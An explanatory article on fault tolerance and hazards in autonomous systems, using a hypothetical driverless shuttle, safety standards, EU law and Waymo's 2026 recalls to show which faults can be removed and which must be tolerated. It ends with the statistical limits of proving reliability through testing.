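# Faults that autonomous systems must tolerate, and hazards that design cannot eliminate

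## Faults, errors, failures and hazards

Fault tolerance is the ability of a system to keep delivering correct or safe service while something in it is faulty. As early as 1834, Dionysius Lardner, writing about Charles Babbage's calculating engine, advised anyone worried about wrong results to "cause the same computations to be made by separate and independent computers", preferably by different methods. *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability* (Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, 2001) traces the idea from Lardner to the first electronic computers, whose parts were so unreliable that builders duplicated or triplicated them. In 1967 Avižienis combined this redundancy with error detection, diagnosis and recovery, and called the result a fault-tolerant system.

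Faults are harder to handle in autonomous systems because a robotaxi, a Mars rover or a software agent chooses its own actions with little human supervision, often in places its designers never saw. Engineers can prevent many faults, or find and remove them before anyone uses the system, but others will appear in service. Radiation flips bits in memory, design mistakes survive testing, and a neural network misreads a scene. The system then has to detect that something is wrong and recover while it is running. Some dangers involve no fault, so they cannot be addressed by removing faults or recovering from them. Distinguishing these cases requires precise definitions of "fault", "error", "failure" and "hazard", which people use almost interchangeably in everyday speech.

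### From a flipped bit to a late stop

The usual definitions come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A *failure* is an event in which a system's behavior departs from correct service. An *error* is an incorrect part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the established or presumed cause of an error.

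Suppose a hypothetical driverless shuttle travels at 10 m/s (36 km/h) and brakes at 4 m/s². Its stopping time is its speed divided by its braking rate, 10/4 = 2.5 s. Its stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by twice its braking rate, 100/8 = 12.5 m. These figures exclude any delay before the brakes engage, and each tenth of a second of delay adds a metre to the stopping distance.

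The shuttle's computer stores the current speed in binary, so 10 m/s is stored as 1010. As the shuttle approaches a stop line, the planner, which determines when to brake, reads this number once to calculate the stopping distance. Suppose that just before this reading, a stray particle strikes the memory and flips one bit, changing 1010 to 1000, which is eight. The flipped bit is the fault, and the stored speed of 8 m/s is the error. Neither has yet affected the shuttle's motion. The planner calculates a stopping distance of 64/8 = 8 m, so the shuttle does not brake until it is 8 m from the line. It crosses the line at 6 m/s and stops 4.5 m beyond it. The failure began 12.5 m before the line, where the shuttle should have started to brake.

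A fault does not always lead to a failure. If the wheel sensor writes a fresh speed into memory before the planner reads the old one, the error caused by the particle disappears unnoticed. A coding mistake can lie *dormant* until a particular input activates it. Even after an error arises, there may be time for fault tolerance to prevent a failure. If the planner reads the bad value 30 m before the line, the shuttle takes 1.75 s to reach the point where it should brake, and any check that catches the wrong number in that time can still prevent the failure.

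Which event counts as the fault depends on one's point of view. To the maker of the memory chip, the chip has failed because it returned a value that nobody had stored in it. For the planner, the same event is an external fault. A shuttle stopped across a stop line is in turn a fault in the traffic around it. One can also trace the causes further back, asking why the memory had no shielding and why somebody thought shielding too expensive. As Avižienis and colleagues put it in the 2001 report, "Fault is a concept that serves to stop recursion". A repair shop stops at the circuit board it can replace, while a semiconductor physicist continues to the particle.

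Avižienis and colleagues judge whether service is correct by the system's purpose, which a written specification may describe badly. A system can therefore meet its specification and still fail, and the failure may become apparent only through its consequences. They concede that people can dispute whether such a system has failed.

### Hazards that need no fault

A *hazard* is a condition that can lead to harm, whether or not anything in the system is faulty. Thomas (2013) defines it as a system state that will lead to a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions. This definition is part of STPA, a hazard analysis method that looks for unsafe interactions between parts as well as broken parts. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) warn beginners against listing "brake failure" as a hazard, since it is only a possible cause of one. A proper entry describes the whole system, such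 as a vehicle that does not keep a safe distance from obstacles. For the shuttle at full speed, the hazard is a person in its path less than 12.5 m ahead.

The shuttle can also enter that condition when every sensor works and every stored number is right. If a child runs out from behind a parked van 8 m ahead, the shuttle reaches the child at 6 m/s even if it brakes at once. This is the same speed at which it crossed the stop line because of the flipped bit. Checking the memory would not prevent this collision, but driving past the van at 8 m/s would, because the shuttle can stop from that speed in 8 m.

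Something close to this happened in Santa Monica, California, on January 23, 2026. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which announced the US road-safety regulator's investigation, records that a driverless Waymo car struck a child who ran across the street near an elementary school from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo reported minor injuries. The company said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. It also said the car had performed exactly as planned, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026).

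The car may have had a fault even if it performed as planned, because the plan may have been wrong. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* put the school-zone limit at 15 mph, so the car was probably speeding slightly. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car at 17 mph needs about 28% more road to brake to a stop than one at 15 mph. NHTSA is investigating whether the car showed appropriate caution given the school, the hour and the children nearby. If it did not, its intended behaviour near schools contained a design fault and the crash was a failure; otherwise, the car hit a child without having a fault. The NTSB, the federal accident investigator, is conducting a separate inquiry and has not yet determined a probable cause.

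A system can have a fault even when no component has failed. Leveson and Thomas collect accidents in which every part met its requirements. In one of them, the Mars Polar Lander's leg sensors gave false signals as the legs deployed. Engineers expected these signals, but nobody had included them in the software requirements. The software registered a landing and shut down the descent engines 40 m above the surface. By the 2004 definitions, the missing requirement is itself a fault, which people introduced during development and could in principle have found. In the case of the child behind the van, there may be no such omission, only a trade-off between speed and risk that somebody has to make.

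### Avoiding faults and accepting them

Avižienis and colleagues group the ways engineers deal with faults into four categories. *Fault prevention* stops faults from occurring or entering the system, for example by shielding the shuttle's memory. *Fault removal* reduces the number and severity of faults through testing and correction before use and maintenance afterwards. *Fault tolerance* avoids failures even when faults are present. *Fault forecasting* estimates how many faults are present, how many more will occur and what their likely effects are; for example, it might estimate how many bits will flip across a fleet of shuttles in a year.

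Prevention and removal together make up *fault avoidance*, the attempt to build a system that has no faults. Tolerance and forecasting make up *fault acceptance*, which deals with systems that do have them. Engineers who rely on avoidance must show that a fault is absent, which may mean ruling out every place it could be, while those who rely on tolerance must show what the system does when the fault is present, which they can often test by introducing one deliberately.

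Neither half is enough alone, because people carry out all four activities imperfectly. Design rules have to be loose enough to be usable, so they don't prevent every fault. Removal misses some faults and can introduce new ones. Off-the-shelf components usually contain faults of their own. Fault-tolerance mechanisms are also designed, so prevention and removal apply to them too.

Waymo seems not to have fully removed the fault that led its robotaxis to drive past stopped school buses. The company issued a software recall in December 2025. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 vehicles over school bus violations in November 2026. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query...* (2026), the regulator found that most of the reported incidents came after the date on which Waymo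 said it had fully deployed the correction. The query is still open, but if that count holds up, the correction did not remove the whole fault.

Fault tolerance has two steps. *Error detection* identifies an error in the system's state. *Recovery* brings the system to a state without the detected error and keeps the fault from acting again. In the shuttle, a check might compare the stored speed with a second sensor's reading. If they disagree, the system could discard the eight and take a fresh reading. The check does not depend on what caused the error, so it would also catch a wrong speed that came from a coding mistake or a broken wheel sensor. A system's *coverage* is the proportion of faults that it detects and recovers from in time, which in practice is below 100%.

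### What autonomy adds

These definitions come from general computing, where the correct output for a given input is usually clear. Lussier, Chatila and colleagues applied them to robots at LAAS, a research laboratory in Toulouse, in *On Fault Tolerance and Robustness in Autonomous Systems* (2004). They call a system autonomous if it selects and executes its actions through planning, execution control, recognising situations or diagnosing its own condition, possibly with learning as well. The LAAS group's follow-up, *Fault Tolerance in Autonomous Systems* (2005), notes that the decision mechanisms that let a robot handle a complex mission in an uncertain place also raise new doubts about its dependability.

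A decision-making component consists of knowledge and inference, and either can be faulty. The shuttle planner's knowledge includes the map, the braking rate and any information about how pedestrians move. Inference is the procedure that uses this knowledge to reach a decision. If the planner assumes a braking rate of 6 m/s² when the actual rate is 4 m/s², it will calculate a stopping distance of 8.3 m even with flawless inference, and the shuttle will stop more than 4 m too late. If the rate is correct but the search routine has a bug, the planner may discard the only safe plan.

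Lussier and colleagues add a source of wrong decisions that involves no mistake by anyone. Ideally a decision procedure is sound (its conclusions are true if its assumptions are), complete (it eventually finds any true conclusion) and tractable (it finishes in a reasonable time). Many planning problems are too hard for all three, so designers deliberately give up some soundness or completeness for speed. For example, a shuttle that needs 2.5 seconds to stop cannot spend ten seconds looking for the best manoeuvre. Searches through possible states are usually sound and complete if they are allowed to finish, whereas neural networks generally guarantee neither property. It is also hard to separate knowledge from inference in a neural network, because the trained weights are used for both. A gap in the training data is most naturally classed as a fault in the knowledge, but engineers cannot find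 the missing entry by inspecting the network.

The LAAS group also sorts faults by origin, as the table sets out for the shuttle.

| Class | Where the fault comes from | Example in the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Adverse physical phenomena | A particle flips a bit; a brake disc wears out |
| Design | People, unintentionally, during development | A coding mistake; a wrong braking rate in the planner |
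| Interaction | Other systems, including users | An operator enters the wrong speed limit; an attacker sends a false position |

This classification cuts across the split between knowledge and inference. Most faults in a planner's knowledge are design faults, but a flipped bit can corrupt a correct map, and an operator can load the map of the wrong town. Avižienis and colleagues classify faults more finely, using eight criteria that yield 31 likely combinations, and their three main groups overlap. For instance, a fault caused by a cosmic ray is both a physical fault and an interaction with the environment.

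### Robustness and fault tolerance

Roboticists used the word *robustness* loosely for coping with trouble. Lussier and colleagues mention that the Santa Fe Institute had recorded seventeen definitions of it across the sciences. In the broad sense, robustness covers every adverse situation and includes fault tolerance, but Lussier and colleagues found it more useful to separate the two. They define robustness as correct service despite an uncertain environment, such as an unexpected obstacle or a change of light that affects the sensors. Fault tolerance is correct service despite faults in the system's own resources, such as a flat tyre, a sensor malfunction or a software fault. By these definitions, the shuttle needs robustness to handle the child behind the van and fault tolerance to handle the flipped bit. In the 2004 taxonomy, by contrast, robustness means dependability despite external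 faults, so readers of both literatures have to check which sense a writer intends.

The LAAS researchers admit that the line between faults and environmental conditions is hard to draw in practice, especially for input and output devices. If the shuttle's camera delivers a washed-out image, the cause could be low sun, which is an environmental condition, or a cracked lens, which is a fault. Mud on the lens could be classed as either. The planner receives much the same useless image in all three cases.

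Learned components make faults even harder to separate from unusual environments. When a perception network fails to recognise an overturned lorry, the environment is unusual, but the training data also has a gap. Which description fits better depends largely on whether overturned lorries belong to the *operating domain*, the set of places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is allowed to work. The remedies also overlap. Lussier and colleagues count the combined use of camera, laser and bumper to find obstacles as a robustness technique, but it also provides fault tolerance, because the robot can still detect obstacles if its camera breaks.

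## Sorting faults and hazards into those to remove and those to tolerate

Safety engineers try the options for handling a fault or hazard in a standard order, starting with removing it. For an autonomous system, removal often fails or costs too much, and engineers can better predict when this will happen by asking a few questions about each fault.

### The order of precedence

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), usually known as MIL-STD-882E, gives a full version of the order. One small hazard on the shuttle is a powered door that can crush a passenger's hand. The first step is to eliminate the hazard by choosing another design, such as an open-sided shuttle with no door. If that is impractical, the engineers alter the design to reduce the risk, for example by fitting a motor too weak to break a finger. The third step is to add engineered features or devices, such as a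 sensor strip that reopens the door on contact. The fourth is to add a warning device, such as a chime. The last is to use signs, procedures, training and protective equipment, which here might mean a sticker on the door and a lesson for the staff.

AcqNotes, a reference site on US defence procurement, reproduces the standard's text, which ranks the steps from most to least effective. The later steps depend on more things going right. Removing the door eliminates the crushing hazard, but a sensor strip has to work, a chime has to reach somebody who can react, and a sticker helps only those who read it. The standard advises against relying on the last step alone when an accident could cause death or severe injury. It also says that where engineers cannot eliminate a hazard, they should reduce the risk to the lowest acceptable level that cost, schedule and performance allow.

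An older edition, the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882C*, had four steps and began with "design for minimum risk", which covered both eliminating hazards and reducing their risk. ISO 12100, the international standard for machine safety, has three steps: inherently safe design, then safeguards and complementary measures such as an emergency stop, then information for the user. The sensor strip belongs to the second step, and the chime and the sticker belong to the third.

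MIL-STD-882E describes engineered features as interrupting the sequence of events that leads to an accident. Most fault tolerance falls in this category, because error detection followed by recovery also interrupts that sequence.

Autonomy makes warnings and training less useful. A warning light in a lorry helps because a driver can see it and brake. The shuttle has no driver, its passengers have no controls, and the child behind the van has had no training. Remote operators, mechanics and police officers can still use warnings and procedures, but they can rarely act within the 2.5 seconds the shuttle needs to stop.

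### The same order in EU law

Two EU laws legally require this order. The Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) covers products from factory presses to warehouse robots. Manufacturers must first eliminate hazards or, where they can't, minimise the risks through safe design. They must then take protective measures against risks they cannot eliminate, and finally tell users about the remaining risks and any training or protective equipment required. The Regulation also requires a form of fault tolerance, in that a fault in a control system's hardware or logic must not lead to a hazardous situation. It applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006.

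The AI Act (2024/1689) sets out a similar order for high-risk AI systems, which include software for screening job applicants and some safety components. Under Article 9(5), providers must eliminate or reduce risks through design and development as far as technically feasible. Where appropriate, they must add mitigation and control measures for risks that cannot be eliminated. They must also give information, and training where appropriate, to the organisations that use the system. The remaining risk must be one the provider judges acceptable.

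Article 15 assumes that some faults will occur in service. It requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its environment. It lists technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans, as one way to achieve this. The article does not quantify "as resilient as possible", so two providers could interpret it very differently.

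The Act, as adopted in 2024, set a start date of 2 August 2026 for the high-risk uses it lists itself and 2 August 2027 for AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Providers should take their deadline from the current consolidated text, not the 2024 version.

Neither law would govern the shuttle directly if it were approved as a road vehicle. The Machinery Regulation excludes such vehicles. The AI Act leaves them to vehicle legislation, in which the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account. An automated warehouse trolley would fall under the Machinery Regulation.

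### Four questions

The order of precedence tells engineers to try elimination first, but it doesn't tell them whether elimination will work. Four questions help with that.

*Can the developers control the cause?* The shuttle's developers chose the braking rate in the planner and can correct it. They cannot stop cosmic rays, forbid vans to park or tell a road crew where to put its cones. Their control depends on contracts as well as physics. If the shuttle's camera came with closed software, only the camera's supplier could fix a bug in that software. Developers can sometimes reduce exposure to a cause they do not control, for instance by routing the shuttle away from a school.

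*Can anyone show before use that the fault is absent?* An engineer can measure how hard the shuttle brakes and compare the result with the number in the planner. A routine that converts the units of an 8-bit speed has only 256 possible inputs, so a test can run them all. But there are 2^(24 million) possible camera images of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels at 24 bits per pixel. Tests of the network that reads those images can cover only a tiny fraction of them, so they can find faults but cannot show that none remain.

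One way to sort faults is by whether they return after repair. If each shuttle in a fleet of 200 suffers one harmful bit flip a year, the fleet will have about four a week, however often its computers restore the right values. Brake discs also wear out again after replacement. But a single correction can remove a coding mistake from every shuttle for good, provided it covers the whole cause. Repairs to learned components are less predictable. Retraining a network on pictures of overturned lorries may teach it to recognise them but leave it just as confused by an overturned caravan, and may also make it worse at something it previously got right.

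*Would eliminating the hazard also eliminate the function?* The shuttle's function is to move among people, and that motion is its main hazard. At 10 m/s it covers a 3 km route in five minutes and needs 12.5 m to stop. At 5 m/s the trip takes ten minutes and the stopping distance falls to about 3 m. At 2 m/s, a little above walking pace, the shuttle can stop in half a metre, but the trip takes 25 minutes and many passengers would rather walk. The developers can reduce the hazard by lowering the speed, but they can eliminate it that way only by stopping the shuttle, which ends the service. A fence along the route would keep people out of the shuttle's path, but it would also keep them from boarding wherever they liked.

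Removing a fault or hazard is enough when the designers control its cause, can show that the cause is gone, can expect it to stay gone, and still have a useful system afterwards. If any of these conditions fails, they also need to tolerate the fault or, if the hazard involves no fault, reduce its risk. They should still remove whatever they can, because a detector that faces fewer errors will miss fewer.

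The fourth question is usually the most open to argument. Everyone would agree that a shuttle that never moves is useless, but one that doesn't run in heavy rain is only less useful. Whether that loss of usefulness is acceptable is partly a commercial decision, and the people who make it may not be the ones who bear the risk.

### Eight cases from the shuttle

The table applies the questions to eight of the shuttle's faults and hazards. The treatments are plausible, but another team could defend different ones.

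| Fault or hazard | Class | Can the designers remove it? | Treatment | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner assumes braking at 6 m/s² instead of 4 | Design fault | Yes, by measuring the brakes and correcting the number | Remove | Brake tests for each model and after each change of parts |
| Search routine discards a safe plan | Design fault | Only the bugs they find | Remove known bugs; add a separate emergency-braking check | Development time; some unnecessary stops |
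| Particle flips a bit | Physical fault | No; shielding only lowers the rate | Tolerate, with error-correcting memory and a second speed sensor | About one-eighth more memory; another sensor |
| Brake disc wears out | Physical fault | No; wear returns after each repair | Replace on schedule; tolerate early failures with a second brake circuit | Parts, weight and time out of service |
| Network misses an overturned lorry | Design fault (gap in training data) | Only for the kinds of object they think of | Retrain; also stop for any large object that the laser scanner detects | Stops for steam, spray and other harmless things |
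| Operator loads the map of the wrong town | Interaction fault | Yes, by having the shuttle choose its map from its position | Remove | A wrong position can now select a wrong map |
| Child runs out from behind a parked van | Hazard without a fault | No, as long as the shuttle shares the street | Reduce speed to 8 m/s beside parked vehicles | 2.5 s more for every 100 m of parked vehicles |
| Water covers the road in an underpass | Hazard without a fault | Yes, by leaving the route out of the operating domain in heavy rain | Eliminate, by suspending the route | No service when passengers may want it most |

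Running the shuttle at a lower speed prevents some collisions with the child and makes others less severe, but some risk remains. If the child appears only 5 m ahead, the shuttle still reaches the child at 4.9 m/s, compared with 7.7 m/s from full speed.

Two of the treatments that appear to remove a problem entirely introduce new dependencies. Automatic map selection removes the operator's mistake but makes the shuttle rely on a correct position estimate in one more way. Suspending the underpass route works only if someone or something recognises heavy rain in time, although this is easier than judging water depth from a moving camera. Unnecessary stops also carry a risk, because a following driver may not expect them.

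### Waymo's recalls and its withdrawal from freeways

Waymo faced the same choices on a much larger scale in 2026. The company owns the recalled cars, so a recall usually means updating their software or restricting where they drive.

In May Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because of flooded roads. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road might slow down for a flooded lane it could not safely cross, but not stop. While Waymo worked on a permanent remedy, it tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps, according to NHTSA's recall acknowledgement. Every affected vehicle had this interim update by April 20. Waymo reduced the number of flooded lanes its cars would meet and gave up some service in bad weather, while the fault in the software remained. The shuttle's treatment for the underpass is similar.

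Closed freeway lanes were harder to deal with. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed in June and amended in July, describes one event on April 11 and five on April 19 in which Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had operational measures in place for closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided on June 8 to recall 3,871 vehicles.

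The filing gives two causes. Sometimes the car failed to recognise the construction zone. In other cases its software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, so the car might enter a closed lane to get away from them. Better recognition would help with the first cause but not necessarily with the second, which lies in how the software prioritises hazards.

The school-bus recall of December 2025 may have involved a similar conflict. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) says that some Waymo cars that had stopped for a bus set off again while its lights were still flashing. The same passage mentions features Waymo designed to keep its cars from impeding priority vehicles. If those features prompted the cars to move, they created a new problem while addressing another.

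The June remedy combined several steps of the order of precedence. Waymo tried to remove the two causes by improving recognition and setting new priorities. The updated software also slowed a car that detected it might be in a construction zone, which reduces the risk without removing the fault. Cutting a car's speed by a quarter shortens its braking distance by about 44%. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned construction zones in advance and keep cars away from them. For recovery, it expanded the help that remote staff could give a car that had entered a zone anyway.

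These measures are not independent. The car slows only when it detects that it may be in a construction zone, so slowing does little if the network misses the zone entirely. Advance information about planned work does not depend on the car's cameras, but it cannot cover unannounced closures. Waymo began the software update on June 16, resumed freeway driving on June 25 and had updated all its driverless vehicles by June 29.

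The entries started again in the autumn, or at least came to light again. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports from the new recall documents that Waymo cars had eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6. On November 6 the company updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes closed off with cones. No one reported a collision or an injury from any of the eleven incidents.

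The June remedy clearly did not remove the whole fault, but it is harder to tell whether it reduced the rate of failure. The June filing lists 13 entries over 38 days in the spring, and the November recall lists 11 over 40 days. If Waymo drove many more freeway miles in the autumn, the rate could have fallen considerably, but we can't tell from the counts alone. The filings also may not count quite the same events, because the June filing describes construction zones and the November recall describes closed lanes.

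California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues Waymo's permit there, barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11 without waiting for the answer. Two incidents prompted the ban, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, until an officer swerved in front of it. The DMV described the freeway service as "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working.

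Waymo stopped its commercial freeway rides in all five of its freeway markets on the same day, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). The ban applied only in California, so the company stopped the rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin voluntarily. The rest of its service continued. Aguilar Prieto counted 13 Waymo operating areas in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026), while Potter counted 15.

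On November 19 Waymo filed two recalls. Rivers put the number of vehicles at 4,488, apparently the entire driverless fleet, with both the fifth and sixth generations of the driving system. The closed-lane recall had no permanent remedy, so Waymo kept the cars off freeways for the time being.

The other recall concerned police officers and emergency workers who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked the officer from view. The software seems to have treated a signal it could no longer detect as one that no longer applied. Waymo has the authority to fix this design fault, and it finished updating the software on November 6, almost two weeks before it filed the recall. A car that remembers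 the officer's last signal should handle this case. How long it should wait for an officer who has walked away is a separate question, since a car that waits too long will block the junction. Waymo cannot prevent people from signaling in different ways or other vehicles from getting between them and the car.

The table compares what each step achieved.

| Step | Removed | Reduced | Gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
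| Interim flood measures, April | Nothing in the driving software | Encounters with flooded lanes | Some service in bad weather |
| June recall, closed construction zones | Possibly some causes of entry | Speed inside a zone; entries into planned zones | Freeway driving until June 25 |
| Software update, November 6 | Not the whole fault, as three entries followed | Possibly exposure to closed lanes | Unclear |
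| Freeway withdrawal, November 11 | Driverless passenger trips through closed freeway lanes | – | Freeway rides in five areas |
| Manual traffic control recall | Probably the failure after a briefly hidden officer | Risk at junctions with manual control | Possibly some time spent waiting |

Of these steps, only the withdrawal eliminated the freeway hazard for driverless passenger rides. It works because Waymo can use its map to rule out freeways before a trip, so the car no longer has to recognise freeway cones, whose positions can change from night to night. The cars are no better at recognising cones, though, and construction zones on city streets remain in their operating domain. Some trips will also move from freeways to streets with more pedestrians and junctions, so part of the risk may move with them.

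This is a commercial example of the fourth question. Waymo can still run a robotaxi service without freeways, so it can eliminate this hazard by avoiding them, although trips become slower and it loses customers. It could not eliminate the hazard of pedestrians without closing down. Waymo evidently regards the loss of freeways as temporary, because it continues to test on them with trained specialists behind the wheel. The specialists can brake, which restores a safeguard that driverless operation had removed.

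The DMV will lift its restriction when Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action, according to ABC News. Potter reported that the department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. The DMV is asking for dependable behaviour around hazards that will keep appearing, and it has not said how many uneventful freeway miles would be enough.

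## Why testing, proof and training leave faults behind

The rarer a failure has to be, the more miles a fleet must drive without one to show that it meets the target. For the strictest targets, no fleet can drive far enough. Engineers can also try to prove mathematically that a program has no faults, or retrain a learned component until it stops making mistakes, but these methods leave faults behind too.

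When engineers say they cannot remove a fault, they may mean that removal is impossible by any method. More often, they mean that they cannot get evidence that the fault is gone, even though it may well be. Sometimes they could remove the fault and get the evidence, but doing both would cost more than it is worth. Only the impossibility is permanent. New sources of evidence can provide what was missing, and cheaper tools can make removal worthwhile.

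### How long a failure-free test must run

The most direct test runs the software as it will run in service and counts the failures. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by Butler and Finelli at NASA, calculates how long such tests would take. It assumes that each input has the same small probability q of causing a failure. The probability that n inputs cause no failures is then (1 − q)^n, which is very close to e^(−nq) when q is small and n is large. If λ is the resulting failure rate per hour, the probability of running for t hours without a failure is e^(−λt).

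Suppose the shuttle's developers want to show that dangerous failures occur less often than p per hour. If the true rate were p or higher, the chance of t hours without a failure would be at most e^(−pt). This bound falls to 5% when t = (ln 20)/p, or about 3/p hours. If the developers see no failure in that time, they can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p.

The table applies the rule to 1,000 shuttles running day and night, which together drive about 8.8 million hours a year.

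| Rate to show, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Test time for 1,000 shuttles | A fleet with exactly this rate fails about once every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 12.5 days | 4 days |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 125 days | 6 weeks |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3.4 years | 14 months |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34 years | 11 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340 years | 114 years |

The last column shows why such low rates are required. At a rate of 10⁻⁷, a large fleet would still have a dangerous failure almost every year. The usual requirement for catastrophic failures in airliners is 10⁻⁹ per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even this leaves about a one in ten chance that a critical system will fail somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

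The 3/p rule gives the shortest possible test. A single failure lengthens it to about 4.7/p hours, even if that failure was bad luck. Software that only just meets the target has a 95% chance of failing at least once in 3/p hours, so software must be much better than the target to have a reasonable chance of passing. Even if the true failure rate is a tenth of p, about one test in four will include a failure.

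Faster testing helps systems that receive inputs infrequently. Butler and Finelli calculated that a program receiving one input a day would need 1.3 years of testing to reach their target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission, if each test took a tenth of a second. A program receiving ten inputs a second would need over a million years, and flight-control computers and the shuttle's planner receive at least that many. A simulator can run thousands of virtual shuttles faster than real time, but the result then also depends on how closely the simulated streets resemble the real ones.

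Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which combine an observer's initial beliefs with new data. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for t₀ hours without failure should put its probability of surviving another t hours at t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of surviving another 1,000 is one half, and the chance of surviving another million is about one in a thousand.

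These results limit what testing can show. The shuttle's software may have no dangerous fault, but a test of affordable length cannot distinguish it from software that fails once in 100 million hours. For a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, cost is the only obstacle to testing, since a large company could run 1,000 shuttles for four months.

Butler and Finelli used data from six experimental programs to extrapolate how reliability improves as developers correct faults. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and just waiting for the last one to appear would take 340,000 years. Voting among several separately written programs does not avoid the problem, because developers would then have to measure how often the programs fail together.

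Progress slows because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, leaving the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini mention data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A single shuttle would probably never encounter such a fault, but a fleet of 1,000 would encounter it about once every five years. If the software had 100 such faults, the fleet would have an error from one of them every two or three weeks, nearly always from a different fault than the time before.

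### Why a software change weakens the evidence

The 3/p rule assumes that the failure rate stays constant throughout the test. Fixing a fault may lower the rate, but it may also introduce another fault, and Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) therefore requires that tests supporting a reliability claim all use the same version of the software.

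Suppose the shuttle company issues new software every month. In a month, 1,000 shuttles drive 730,000 hours, which can support a claim of about 4 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour. This is 40 times weaker than a claim of 10⁻⁷, and the count starts again with each new version. The company could stop updating the software for 3.4 years to complete the test, but it would have to leave known faults in place.

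Discarding all the old evidence seems wasteful if the new version differs by only a few lines. Bayesian methods can estimate how much of it still counts if the assessor states some beliefs in advance. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) gives an example with road deaths. American drivers have about one fatal accident per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that a driverless car does no worse takes 275 million miles without a fatal accident. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than American drivers needs only 69 million.

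The reduction is large, but it requires the assessor to be nearly certain, before testing, of far more than the test will show. That confidence would normally come from checks on the design and the code, but Bishop and colleagues observe that machine learning undermines the mature methods for these checks.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) describes a car that has driven safely in one city through the winter and must now drive there in summer. The assessor has to give only a few constraints on the probability distribution for the failure rate, rather than a full distribution. Here, the assessor is 80% confident that the car fails in no more than one in 10,000 traffic scenarios in each season. The assessor is also 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, partly because adverse conditions make up 9% of summer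 scenarios and 14% of winter ones. The method searches all the distributions that fit these constraints and reports the lowest confidence that any of them gives.

After 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter ones, the assessor can be at least 84.4% confident that the car fails in fewer than one in 1,000 summer scenarios. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this confidence to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would. More winter scenarios add almost nothing, because the remaining doubt is whether winter evidence applies to summer.

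In this example the software stays the same and only the season changes. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates in this framework to future work, although earlier methods can carry evidence over to a new version that the assessor believes is an improvement. That belief is harder to justify than a belief about the weather, because the assessor can measure rain and darkness before the summer begins but usually can't tell that a fix is bad until it fails.

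Records of past failures also need enough detail to distinguish one type of failure from another. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that either allows a driving decision or intervenes. In their example, it makes four mistakes in 50,000 decisions: two unnecessary interventions and two missed dangers. A log that recorded only "four failures" would be consistent with anywhere from zero to four missed dangers. They found that such coarse data can lead to dangerously optimistic claims even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously.

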